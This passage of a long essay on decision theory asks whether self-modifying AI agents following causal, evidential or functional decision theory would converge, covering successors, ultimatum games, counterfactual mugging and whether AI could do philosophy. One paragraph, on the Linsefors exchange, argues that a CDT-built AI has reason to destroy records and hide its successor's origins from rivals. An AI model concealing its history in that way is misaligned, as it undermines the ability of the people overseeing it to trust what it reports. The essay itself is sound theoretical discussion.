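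## The view that self-modification is good enough

Self-modification may give an agent a good enough decision procedure even if agents with different starting theories never come to share one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for this in reply to Garrabrant's claim about updateless theories and successors. Garrabrant had complained that successors are opaque, because to predict what an agent X will do, one must first work out what X will turn itself into, and then what that new agent will do. Christiano agreed that this makes successors unsatisfying to think about, but did not see why it would make X bad to build. He suggested that if we trust X's decisions, we should also trust its decision to replace itself, and that if we don't trust them, we are in trouble anyway.

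Christiano is right that choosing a successor is one decision among many, and that X's successor adds no errors of judgement to X's own. CDT's successor pays the blackmailer in Retro Blackmail, but so would CDT itself. This doesn't settle whether to trust X in the first place. Demski and colleagues point out that people face this question about AI systems, just as an agent faces it about its later self. Someone who accepts CDT will trust a CDT agent's choice of successor, because they would make the same choice. Someone who accepts EDT or FDT will trust the agent to prepare for future predictors, but will expect it to mishandle predictions already made.

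Christiano accepts that a poor decision theory would do some harm, but he thinks other problems matter more, such as keeping an AI system's searching and learning in line with what its designers want. In his view, failure there is much more likely to be fatal, and better decision theory would not help. He also sees a reasonable chance that systems that defer to human judgement will make the decision theory problem obsolete.

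### Cohen's case for building a causal decision theorist

The AI researcher Michael Cohen goes further and argues that designers should build an AI that follows CDT. He argues that if code affects the world only through the actions it selects, the best code is that of a CDT agent, because such an agent picks the actions that do most to bring about its goal. But code can also affect the world in other ways, since other agents may read it and react to it. The best code then depends on details of the world, such as whether anyone holds a grudge against a particular program.

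Designers don't need to work out those details, because a capable CDT agent would. If it found a better program than itself, it would shut itself down and start that program. Cohen defines CDT's successor as the program that best turns the available energy, hardware, sensors and actuators into whatever the agent values, and he doesn't expect this program to have a simple formula. He adds that nobody has yet fully defined an FDT agent, which counts in favour of building the CDT agent and letting it find the successor.

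CDT agents can also cooperate more than their critics sometimes suggest. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, describes a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose two CDT agents each submit this program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and the programs can read each other's code. Both programs cooperate, and each agent gets 2. An agent that submitted anything else would cause the other's program to defect, and would get at most 1. Each agent therefore has an ordinary causal reason to stick with the cooperative program. The test for identical code is brittle, but other programs achieve the same result by proving facts about each other's behaviour.

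DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to a pair of trades. A market will offer Alice and Bob one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the roles are reversed. They cannot make side payments. If both accept whichever trade is offered, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50. Some defenders of logical decision theory (the family that includes FDT) count this case in their theory's favor, because its followers would accept even the losing trade. DiGiovanni replies that a CDT agent could commit to the same policy in advance. If Bob has made no commitment and first considers cooperating when he sees the losing trade, he needs a separate reason to think that Alice's decision depends on his.

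A commenter objected that if CDT agents have to commit to acting like followers of logical decision theory, then logical decision theory has won. DiGiovanni answers that they will do so only where the commitment affects how others treat them. Elsewhere, they would give something up by acting this way and, according to CDT, gain nothing.

### Where the successors agree

CDT and EDT give a rewrite the same value if it is correlated with the outcome only through its own effects. In the notation of Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, the condition is:

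P(o | install D) = P(o | do(install D))

EDT uses the left side, the probability of outcome o given the news that the agent installs procedure D. CDT uses the right side, where "do" means that installing D can change the probability only of things it can affect. If the two sides are equal for every outcome and every available procedure, a CDT agent and an EDT agent with the same beliefs and preferences will rank the procedures the same way. An FDT agent will agree with their ranking as long as no one else is running or predicting its decision about what to install.

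The condition holds when a predictor examines the successor's code, when someone copies the successor, or when a trading partner reads the code before making an offer. In these cases, all three agents would install procedures that take one box, cooperate with their copies and keep useful promises.

CDT's successor takes just one box only if the prediction depends on the rewrite. If the predictor works from an old copy of the parent's code, the successor still takes both boxes, even when the prediction is made after the rewrite, as it did when the prediction was based on Monday's scan.

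Something similar happens among people who resemble each other. Suppose a woman adopts the procedure of CDT's successor at twenty, and spends the next summer with friends whose views on voting come to match hers. The procedure will take this similarity into account only if the friends' votes depend on her having adopted it, perhaps because she told them and they decided to follow her. If the same books merely influenced them all, her adopting the procedure makes no difference to how they vote, so it will ignore the similarity even though the similarity arose after the change.

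The theories still agree in a wide range of cases. According to Arbital, logical decision theory and CDT are likely to give extremely similar advice in most of everyday life, where people have only rough ideas of how others reason. Most people who deal with an agent respond to its actions or to what they can learn about it now, and the agent can influence both by modifying itself.

### The $9.99 ultimatum

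Yudkowsky argues that CDT's successor would do badly even against a rival that appears long after the rewrite. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In the standard economic analysis, the proposer should offer $1 and the responder should take it, because $1 is better than nothing.

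A follower of logical decision theory might refuse low offers just often enough to make them less profitable for the proposer than an even split. In Arbital's example, the responder accepts $4 with 83% probability, which gives the proposer an expected 0.83 × $6, or $4.98. It accepts $3 with 71% probability, which gives the proposer an expected $4.97. An even split gives the proposer $5.

A responder can treat a CDT proposer much more harshly. If the proposer knows that the responder will refuse anything below $9.99, it offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. An FDT responder that can foresee this has a reason to refuse anything less.

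Yudkowsky used this example in an exchange with Cohen on Facebook in 2018. Cohen had written that he was more than 99% confident of an "existential win", in which humanity's future is secure, if people built a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals. He agreed with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on almost everything else, and wanted to know why it thought such an agent would fail. Yudkowsky replied that CDT might be good enough for a first AI with a limited task, if the AI considered only a bounded range of things, was not superintelligent in every domain and could not freely rewrite itself. Without those limits, he argued, an FDT agent could take nearly everything the CDT agent had.

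Cohen asked why a CDT agent with no rivals yet couldn't work all this out and replace itself with something unexploitable before a rival appeared. Yudkowsky answered that the CDT agent would expect an FDT rival to ignore the replacement. The rival would simulate the parent's reasoning, find that the parent was going to build a successor that gives in, and hold out for $9.99. The parent doesn't think its decision can change the result of that simulation, so it expects the rival to demand $9.99 no matter what successor it builds. It therefore prefers a successor that accepts the remaining cent to one that refuses and gets nothing. Yudkowsky concluded that CDT agents "lose all the precommitment wars", and so do the agents they build.

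This is the reasoning of Retro Blackmail applied to a rival that may not exist yet, so the parent has to predict what the rival will do. Let s be the probability that the rival will hold out for $9.99 whatever the parent builds. Otherwise, suppose the rival reads the successor's code and demands as much as the successor will give. The parent can then compare a firm successor, which never offers more than $5, with a yielding one:

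Expected gain from a firm successor = (1 − s) × $5

Expected gain from a yielding successor = $0.01

The firm successor is better unless s is above 99.8%. A CDT agent that is merely worried about stubborn rivals should therefore build a firm successor. A successor that could tell the two kinds of rival apart would do better still, since it could stand firm against those that respond to its code and yield to those that don't. But an FDT agent that foresaw this would have a reason to be unresponsive. Yudkowsky's argument works if the CDT agent or its successor can reliably recognise unresponsive rivals, and is much weaker otherwise.

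The FDT agent also takes a risk, because it gets nothing if it refuses $5 from a successor that really is firm. DiGiovanni argues more generally that an agent cannot count on its firm demand to make the other side give in, because the other side may have made its own firm demand for the same reason. Yudkowsky's claim that CDT agents lose every such contest is therefore too strong.

Cohen next replied that an FDT agent could not define which agents count as a CDT agent's successors, an argument he developed in a later essay. If the FDT agent bullies every agent created after some CDT agent existed, it bullies everyone, because some humans have already followed CDT. If it bullies only those with goals like a CDT agent's, it still bullies any AI with humanlike goals, for the same reason. If it bullies agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, and whatever those agents made on purpose, then a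 single CDT researcher or ancestor could expose an AI to bullying even if the AI had never followed CDT. Cohen doubted that competent agents would behave like this. Yudkowsky answered that CDT's successor is a particular algorithm, which CDT agents would tend to build and which is as well defined as CDT itself.

The definition is less of an obstacle than Cohen suggests. An FDT agent can decide whom to bully without tracing anyone's ancestry, by asking whether a policy of refusing low offers from a given agent would have changed how that agent's maker built it. CDT followers in the nineteenth century did not raise meek children to satisfy a future AI, so the AI gains nothing by refusing low offers from their descendants. But a superintelligence that models its future rivals in detail might build a meek successor to satisfy them.

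Cohen also rightly argued that the successor a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries the agent expects. He concluded that the successor could be almost anything. If future FDT agents would treat a particular kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind. But this protects the successor only if FDT agents base their treatment on its code. They might instead treat two identical programs differently because a CDT agent built one of them. Cohen points out that such a problem is "unfair" by Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition, since the outcome depends on more than what the agent does in the dilemma. That may excuse CDT as a theory, but the successor still loses money.

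The FDT agent has to know where identical programs came from to treat them differently. Linda Linsefors asked in the same discussion how it would find out. A successor could hide its history, pretend it had always followed something like logical decision theory, or leave others unsure. This is the best practical reply to Yudkowsky. The CDT parent can affect what evidence its rivals find, so by its own theory it has reason to destroy records and build a firm successor. An FDT agent that was unsure of the successor's origin would risk losing $5 by holding out. Hiding would fail if someone already had the original code, or could reconstruct it from papers and people the parent had not reached.

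Cohen finally replied that an unbounded first AI would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from building a rival. Even a less capable AI would count as a success only if it did the same, so once designers knew how to achieve that, a different decision theory would add nothing. Cohen admitted that if his case rested on this point, he would have conceded a good deal. The reply works against rivals built after the first AI takes control. It does not show that a CDT agent would take control, since a human blackmailer with a copy of its original code could exploit it before then. The AI also could not prevent rivals that already existed elsewhere, such as an alien AI.

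Yudkowsky also argued that studying logical decision theory is useful even if designers settle for CDT, because understanding it would help them know which restrictions a CDT system needs. He compared two programmers who both choose mergesort, a method of sorting data. One understands the alternative, quicksort, but finds mergesort easier to debug. The other chooses mergesort because it is the best method they can understand. Yudkowsky would trust the first programmer much more.

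### Value beyond the agent's causal reach

In the comments on Cohen's essay, a critic described a problem that a CDT agent cannot solve by modifying itself. If reality includes distant places that can never affect us, some of them may contain agents who reason much as we do. Each agent could then face a prisoner's dilemma with the others, in which all do better by their own values if each gives some weight to what the others want. A CDT agent would defect, and so would every successor it built, because none of them could affect what the distant agents do. The critic believes that most of the value we could create lies in such places, so building a CDT agent could cause a catastrophic loss.

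Cohen replied that nothing anyone does can improve places beyond their causal reach. He argued that a person who changes their decision procedure changes which algorithm their brain runs, but not what any algorithm outputs, which is a mathematical fact. The critic agreed that nobody can change mathematics but would cooperate anyway, arguing that nobody can change the future in a deterministic world either, and that this is no reason to walk off a cliff. Cohen admitted that he would defect against his own twin, though he would rather be someone who didn't. He explained this preference as only a wish to be playing against a cooperator.

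Cohen and the critic disagree about whether the successor gives up anything, which is the original disagreement between CDT and its rivals. By CDT's standard, the successor gives up nothing that anyone could have had, but by the standards of EDT and FDT it may give up a great deal, depending on how many distant agents reason similarly and how much they could do for one another.

Similar losses are possible in ordinary elections. Arbital describes one with a million voters and an outcome worth $1 billion, in which 50,000 people vote the same way for the same reason and their side wins by 3% of the vote. Under CDT, none of them gets any credit, because their side would have won without any one of their votes. Under logical decision theory, they can jointly take credit for $1 billion of value, in exchange for 50,000 trips to the polls. If their reasoning was already alike before any of them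 adopted a new decision procedure, CDT's successor would ignore the similarity and might stay at home. How much that matters depends on how closely real voters' decisions are linked, which voters can only estimate.

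## The view that philosophical argument can bring agents together

An agent that uses CDT to judge its possible replacements never finds a reason to care about correlations that formed before its rewrite, however well it calculates. Wei Dai thinks philosophical reasoning could give it such a reason. He suggested this in the comments on *General purpose intelligence* (2012), a draft paper that Stuart Armstrong posted on the forum LessWrong.

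Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. He called it very unlikely that superintelligent agents would all converge on the same goals, because designers with their own goals would do everything they could to stop an AI from drifting away from those goals, and nearly all of them would have to fail for convergence to occur.

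Dai replied that an AI might need "philosophical ability", meaning something like the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to formalise, to improve itself beyond a certain point. The same ability might lead every agent that has it to the same goal. Armstrong asked why anyone should believe this of philosophical ability when nobody would believe it of mathematical ability. Dai answered with a comparison to decision theory. How to choose and what to value are both questions about what an agent ought to do, and humans use philosophical reasoning on both. A CDT agent that modifies itself to use "XDT", Dai's name for CDT's successor, does so by calculation and then keeps that theory, and it has no tendency to rethink its goals either.

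Another commenter objected that a CDT agent doesn't need philosophy to change its decision theory. If the agent knew it would face Newcomb's problem, the commenter argued, it could work out that it would do better with timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Dai pointed out that the agent would install XDT instead, and that XDT fails to cooperate with agents who lived before the rewrite. The commenter accepted this.

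Dai's evidence for a single philosophical ability is thin, since it only compares humans with animals, simple programs and idealised maximisers. He acknowledged that the correlation might be accidental. Agents could also agree about decision theory without agreeing about goals. Two agents might both come to accept FDT while one wants paperclips and the other wants to feed the hungry. Armstrong could therefore be right about goals even if argument leads agents to agree on how to choose.

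### How philosophical revision works

Philosophers often test a general principle, such as CDT's rule that an agent should hold fixed whatever it cannot affect, by working out what it implies in a particular case and comparing the result with the verdict that seems right. If the two conflict, they can change the principle, give up the verdict or describe the case differently. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a reasoner's principles and verdicts support each other and no further change seems worth making. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice.

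Someone who starts with CDT might revise her theory several times as she considers the standard cases. She thinks it is right to take one box in Newcomb's problem, so she moves to EDT. She drops EDT because it implies that she shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which seems wrong to her. She returns to it after hearing the "tickle defence": an agent with the lesion can feel its craving before it decides, and once it has noticed the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion. But an agent who follows EDT also pays $100 million in Evidential Blackmail, where paying is evidence of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. This persuades her to choose among whole policies instead. She makes each change because she has found a reason to think that a theory is mistaken, or that she was wrong to reject it, and not because she has calculated what the change would earn her.

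Reasoners also try to remove arbitrary features from their theories, and Dai considers a distaste for arbitrariness a major part of philosophical reasoning. The most obvious arbitrary feature of CDT's successor is its reference to the time of the rewrite, which is seven o'clock in Arbital's example. Someone describing rational choice from scratch would have no reason to mention that time.

A defender of CDT can reply that the date isn't arbitrary, because it marks the limit of what the parent could affect. The commenter who had pressed Dai made the related point that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve its goals, but giving up an arbitrary goal doesn't help achieve that goal. It is less clear whether a decision theory should be treated like a belief or a goal. If there are facts about how an agent should choose, its decision theory can be wrong in the way a belief can, but the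 agent also uses that theory to calculate whether correcting a mistake is worthwhile. The complaint about seven o'clock will therefore persuade an agent only if the agent dislikes arbitrariness for its own sake or takes it as a sign of error. Another participant in the thread said that designers should simply build agents that value rationality for itself, just as carmakers fit brakes, but offered no design.

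Instrumental self-modification and philosophical revision can both end in a stable decision theory. A fixed point of self-modification only has to look best by its own standard, while an equilibrium of philosophical revision has to survive every case and argument the reasoner has found.

### Why different starting points might lead to the same theory

If one decision theory is correct and good reasoning tends to lead to it, agents who start with CDT, EDT and FDT should approach the same answer, much as mathematicians with different hunches come to accept the same theorem. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that when AI systems that reason in very different ways reach the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence that it is true, and that people should trust them less on questions where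 they disagree.

Agents could also converge because they share standards of argument, whether or not those standards lead to a truth. Suppose Alice is 90% confident in CDT and 10% confident in FDT, and Bob's confidence is the other way round. They hear five independent arguments, and both think that each one favours FDT over CDT by a factor of three. Five such arguments multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243:

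Alice's odds for FDT = 1/9 × 243 = 27 to 1

Bob's odds for FDT = 9 × 243 = 2,187 to 1

Alice is now about 96% confident in FDT and Bob is more than 99.9% confident, so their starting points hardly matter. If Alice had thought that each argument favoured CDT by the same factor, she would have ended up at 2,187 to 1 for CDT, further from Bob than before they started talking.

Decision theorists share some standards. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has recommended several for philosophy in general. According to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), which criticises his approach, he prefers precision to profundity and wants philosophers to build formal models that make testable predictions and to respect the results of other disciplines. Decision theory does well by these standards. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on what each theory recommends in Newcomb's problem and how much money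 its followers get, but they disagree about whether getting more money is evidence that a theory is correct.

A short exchange in the comments on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) suggests how argument might help bring agents together. One commenter was baffled by someone who admitted that one-boxers end up richer but still defended two-boxing. Another replied that this outcome is more or less part of the problem's setup, so anyone surprised by the combination has probably misunderstood two-boxers. The second commenter explained that some two-boxers think that in a deterministic world their choice is settled by the laws of nature and the past, neither of which they can choose. They conclude that they have no free choice to the extent that they are predictable, and they use whatever freedom they do have to take the extra $1,000. The first commenter thanked the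 second for both points.

A two-boxer of this kind could change their mind about Newcomb's problem because of an argument about free will. A CDT agent that calculates the value of a rewrite never considers the question of free will, since it has already decided what to hold fixed. Philosophical argument can change an agent's mind in more ways than calculation can, because views about choice depend on views about causation, freedom and probability, and an argument about any of these may lead someone to revise the rest.

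People who agree about cases may still disagree about theories. Dai takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but he declined to co-author their paper on FDT. He was not convinced that a decision theory needs to consider what would happen if a fixed procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give. He thought it might be enough to treat the output as evidence, as EDT does.

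### Why the result carries no date

The comparison of an agent and its predictor to two calculators holds regardless of when the calculators were built. An agent that accepts FDT because of this comparison therefore has no reason to treat copies made before it accepted FDT differently from copies made afterward. In Soares and Fallenstein's twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose the original and its copy both hear the argument at t = 3, after the copying. They are identical and deterministic, so either both accept it or both reject it. If they accept it, both cooperate and each gets 2. Two CDT agents whose first chance to rewrite themselves comes at t = 3 get only 1 each.

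The timing can still matter indirectly. If the original hears the argument and the copy does not, the copy still follows CDT and defects whatever the original does. Under FDT, the original then defects too, since it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Whenever the copy was made, the original defects because the two no longer reason alike, and it would cooperate if the copy had also been persuaded.

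### A test case: counterfactual mugging

Agents who behave identically may do so on different grounds, and counterfactual mugging can separate those grounds. Take a version with larger stakes than before, in which a perfect predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

Policy of paying = ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

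Policy of refusing = $0

Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. If it is right with probability a, a policy of paying is worth $5,000a − $50, and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000(1 − a), because the predictor sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) works through a similar problem, in which the AI has to examine the predictor's program and estimate its accuracy. Dai also checks that his theory still works in cases where ordinary updating works well. If the AI has to predict the colour of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white balls, it gives the same probabilities as an agent that updates on each draw.

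An agent might pay $100 because it committed itself to paying before the toss, when CDT and EDT both rated the commitment at $4,950. Or it might pay because it thinks that updateless choice is right. Nobody can tell which from the payment alone if the agent had a chance to commit itself in advance. So suppose that the predictor studied the agent and tossed the coin last year, before the agent had heard of the problem or made any commitment. The agents then choose as follows:

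| When the agent first considers the problem | CDT agent | EDT agent | Agent convinced that updateless choice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction and the toss | Commits to paying | Commits to paying | Pays |
| After both, but before learning the result | Refuses | Commits to paying | Pays |
| After learning that the coin landed tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

In the middle row, the CDT agent treats last year's prediction as settled, so a commitment to pay has an expected cost of $50 and no benefit. The EDT agent treats making the commitment as evidence that the predictor expected it to pay, so it still values the commitment at $4,950. In the bottom row, both know they have lost the toss, and only the agent that believes in updateless choice pays.

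The table assumes that the agent cares only about its own money in the world it observes, and that it is sure it is not a simulation. If it thought that the predictor might be simulating it, it could pay so that the real agent gets $10,000. It could also pay if it cared about what happens in a world where the coin landed heads. In neither case would it need to have made a commitment or to believe in updateless choice.

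A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argued that consistency is enough to make an agent fully updateless. If someone offers today to turn an agent into one that will pay in a counterfactual mugging tomorrow, the agent should accept by ordinary expected utility reasoning. That is a good argument about tomorrow's coin, but it gives the agent no reason to pay when it already knows that yesterday's coin landed tails.

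To cover yesterday's coin, someone has to argue that the moment of commitment is arbitrary. An EDT agent that is happy to commit itself for every coin tossed after nine this morning would agree to treat a coin tossed a minute earlier the same way, if it doesn't know how that coin landed. If it knows that the coin landed tails, the two cases differ by more than a minute, because the agent also knows that the $10,000 will never come. *Two Types of Updatelessness* explains why this knowledge makes paying hard to justify. In some problems, an updateless agent gets the extra money itself, but in counterfactual mugging the money goes to a possible version of the agent that the one choosing no longer believes exists. An argument that persuades someone to take one box may therefore fail to persuade them to pay.

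Accepting updateless choice also leaves open which prior to use. In the same discussion, someone considered a predictor that would have given the agent $100 if the second prime number had been 4, and suggested judging the offer from the predictor's state of ignorance. Another participant objected that an agent shouldn't pay real money for the sake of a world it always thought incredibly unlikely, just because the predictor thought that world likely. The first person decided that they had been wrong. But the other participant had meanwhile added a note saying that the suggestion might be right after all for updateless agents that bargain well with agents like themselves, so the two briefly disagreed again.

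### How Spohn came to take one box

Spohn has explained his change of mind more fully than most decision theorists. He came to think that two-boxers were wrong to blame the predictor for their smaller payoffs, and he wanted an account of Newcomb's problem that supported one-boxing while keeping what he thought CDT had got right. He found it through the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983.

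A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. You get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, because the scan will be over. If you can see this in advance, it seems you can't form the intention.

Spohn argues that the usual diagram of this problem leaves out the decision itself. The diagram has no causal arrow between drinking and the result of the scan, so drinking looks like a pure loss. But if you make up your mind before midnight, your decision causes both the scan result and what you do at noon. Deciding to drink therefore brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, while deciding not to drink brings neither. Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink, and that at noon you should drink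 without reconsidering, because being ready to reconsider would mean you had never really decided.

He then applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. The prediction and the choice are correlated, though neither causes the other, so they should have a common cause. Ellery Eells said this in 1982, but he left the common cause unspecified and assumed that it could influence the choice only through the agent's intention. On that assumption, an agent that knows its own intention learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, so it should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the common cause is the agent's decision, which exists early enough to influence the predictor. In that case, deciding to take one box makes it more likely that box B is full, and CDT itself recommends taking one box.

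To show that his view isn't just EDT, Spohn compares two versions of the smoking problem. One is like the smoking lesion problem, and there he still advises smoking. In the other, the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational agent would then avoid having the desire, and so would not smoke. He says Newcomb's problem resembles the second version.

Spohn's reasoning closely fits the method of reflective equilibrium. He trusted a new verdict about Newcomb's problem, kept his old verdict about the smoking lesion problem, and changed his description of what causes what until a single principle gave both. He began with CDT and arrived at the same choices as FDT in these two problems, although he accepts neither FDT nor its explanation. His conclusion recommends taking one box even if the predictor did its work before he changed his mind, which CDT's successor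 cannot do. This requires him to have been committed to one box all along without knowing it, which he admits may be the weak part of his account.

His case shows that argument can greatly change the views of a committed causal decision theorist. It is weaker evidence that argument moves people in a particular direction, because Neal knows the same problem and many of the same arguments but defends taking both boxes.

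### Whether an AI could do the philosophy

Spohn was a two-boxer for more than twenty years before he changed his mind. Dai hopes that an AI could do this kind of thinking faster and better. In 2019, he wrote that it seemed bad to put superhuman amounts of computation into anything except philosophy, because any current decision theory might contain flaws that other agents could exploit. In 2026, he repeated that an early self-improving AI should ideally solve decision theory for itself "by doing good philosophy". He distinguished this from using its current decision theory to reason about its flaws, which is how CDT arrives at its successor.

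Yudkowsky had rejected the idea in 2012. He doubted any proposal to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its designers could not answer themselves. He argued that such questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because they need more computation than a human mind can do. If people knew the procedure, they could probably run it themselves with fairly little computing power. He asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

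Bentham's Bulldog gives the best reply to this, though not in answer to Yudkowsky. People know some things they can't check, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a long past. Evolution selected for a general ability to reason, not for getting Newcomb's problem right, and philosophical knowledge came with that ability, though nobody could have written down the procedure. Developers could perhaps reproduce the ability in the same way, and they can also aim at philosophical skill directly. Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

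The reply shows that an AI might answer philosophical questions that its designers can't. Yudkowsky's main worry was that the designers would have no good reason to trust the answers. Bentham's Bulldog discusses two plans that try to give them a reason. In the first, human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. The second plan comes from the AI researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different rules for forming beliefs and test them on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the AIs whose rules did best.

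Shulman's plan could expose an AI that reasons carelessly, but it might not help much with decision theory, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer can be equally good at proving theorems and predicting the weather. Bentham's Bulldog accepts a more general version of this problem, which is that careful reflection may only make an agent's beliefs more coherent, so an agent that starts from the wrong intuitions may end up with a consistent but wrong theory. On Forethought's podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubted that AIs could grade each other well enough for the first plan. The discussion also covered the risk that people would reject AI conclusions that seemed weird and so lock in something mediocre. Such people could easily reject a decision theory that recommends paying in counterfactual mugging.

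Williamson gives another reason for optimism, because he thinks philosophy is a science like any other, with methods no stranger than those of mathematics or biology, and that it advances through small contributions from thousands of people. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* infers that, if he is right, AIs able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post contrasts this with Dai's view, and leans towards Dai. He said in 2023 that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to use different methods, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques happened to suit both. A commenter added that logic and set theory formalise mathematics and that Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data, formalises science, however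 imperfectly. Philosophy has nothing comparable, which makes it harder to train an AI to do it well.

In the summer of 2026, a commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) disputed the claim that human experts think differently from, and better than, language models. Leiter Reports (2026) criticised philosophers who treat their subject as a search for important truths, where how one reaches the answer matters no more than it would for a cure for cancer. How an agent reaches the answer does matter for convergence. Suppose a CDT agent accepts FDT only because a trusted AI recommends it. It now believes the same theory as an agent convinced by the calculators, but it may not know what to do when the two agents' reasoning is similar but not identical. And if another trusted AI recommends EDT tomorrow, the agent will have no argument against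 switching.

Dai himself considers bad philosophy a serious risk. He worries less that an AI would settle on CDT or its successor than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as thinking about a rival for too long. Suppose that two agents have to divide $10, and one of them tends to simulate the other in detail before bargaining. If the other expects this, it can gain by committing to accept nothing less than $9. The first agent discovers the commitment and has to choose between $1 and nothing. If it had been known to stop thinking sooner, its rival would have had no reason to make the commitment, but understanding this afterwards does not recover the $9.

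Dai also thinks that a convincing argument can still turn out to be flawed. He has pointed out that Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction both once looked very good but turned out to be incomplete or not quite right. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) describes how such problems led him from decision theory to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He says that he has made little progress on it by himself and that almost nobody else is working on it. One commenter replied that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and Dai agreed that this was possible. If the commenter is right, agents that share enough standards can still come to agree by argument, but an agent with different standards would not be making a mistake by keeping its own view. One topic of Forethought's June 2026 interview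 with Dai was whether a good future requires philosophical convergence at all, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough.

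## The view that neither process leads to one theory

Philosophical argument may fail to bring agents to one decision theory, just as self-modification does. An agent that rewrites itself judges each replacement by the theory it already follows. Similarly, an agent that reflects on philosophical arguments, as Dai hopes an AI would, judges them by the intuitions and standards it already has. Agents that start with different intuitions and standards may never agree, however long they think.

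### Like values, or like priors

In 2026, Eli Tyre asked on LessWrong why the early Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had wanted to solve decision theory before anyone built a self-improving AI. The institute expected that most parts of the first such AI would be flawed and that the AI would find and replace them. Tyre didn't see why decision theory should be an exception.

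One participant replied that decision theory is "probably more like values than empirical beliefs", because they saw no reason to think that sufficiently intelligent agents would all adopt the same one. As evidence, they cited the fact that CDT and EDT have different successors. They thought the choice of a universal prior, which assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, might be subjective in the same way.

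A critic found this extremely unlikely and suggested that greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with their copies. Someone else pointed out that a self-modifying CDT agent would cooperate only with copies that its commitment could affect. The critic accepted that convergence would be incomplete but still rejected the comparison with values. The critic thought decision theories were more like the prior probabilities of Bayesian reasoners, which also converge only within classes.

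Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol watch someone toss a coin that either is fair or has two heads. Alice starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that it has two heads, Bob thinks there is a 50% chance, and Carol gives the idea a probability of zero. Each head is twice as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, so ten heads in a row multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Their probabilities that the coin has two heads change as follows:

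| | At the start | After 10 heads | After 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| Bob | 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| Carol | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alice and Bob end up agreeing, but no number of heads will change Carol's mind, because she gave zero probability to the coin being unfair, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Her arithmetic is correct. After twenty heads in a row, she concludes that she has seen a fair coin do something that happens about once in a million attempts.

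A CDT agent that only calculates the value of rewrites is in Carol's position. When it compares procedures on Tuesday, it gives no weight to their correlation with Monday's prediction, however accurate the predictor is. In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, dxu makes a similar comparison, writing that such an agent was born with "too dumb of a prior" for self-modification to save it. A person who favours CDT but thinks FDT might be right is more like Alice, because arguments for FDT can raise the small probability that person gives it.

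The critic guessed that all actual minds would fall into one class, but was not confident and said the question had not been studied. Even agents that rule nothing out can diverge if they interpret the evidence differently. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes earlier work in which Bayesian agents' beliefs diverged after they received the same evidence. The agents disagreed about how likely that evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Decision theorists disagree in this way about the fact that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. Spohn came to see it as a sign that two-boxers were mistaken. A two-boxer who thinks the predictor simply rewards irrational people would expect one-boxers to be richer anyway, and so learns nothing from it.

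Differences between priors also last longer in updateless agents. Suppose Alice and Bob are updateless and face the counterfactual mugging in which a perfect predictor asks for $100 on tails and would have given a payer $10,000 on heads. Before the toss, Alice thought heads had a 50% chance and Bob thought it had a 0.5% chance. Both have now seen the coin land tails, so they agree about what happened, but they still compare policies using their original priors. For Alice, a policy of paying is still worth $4,950, but for Bob it has a negative value:

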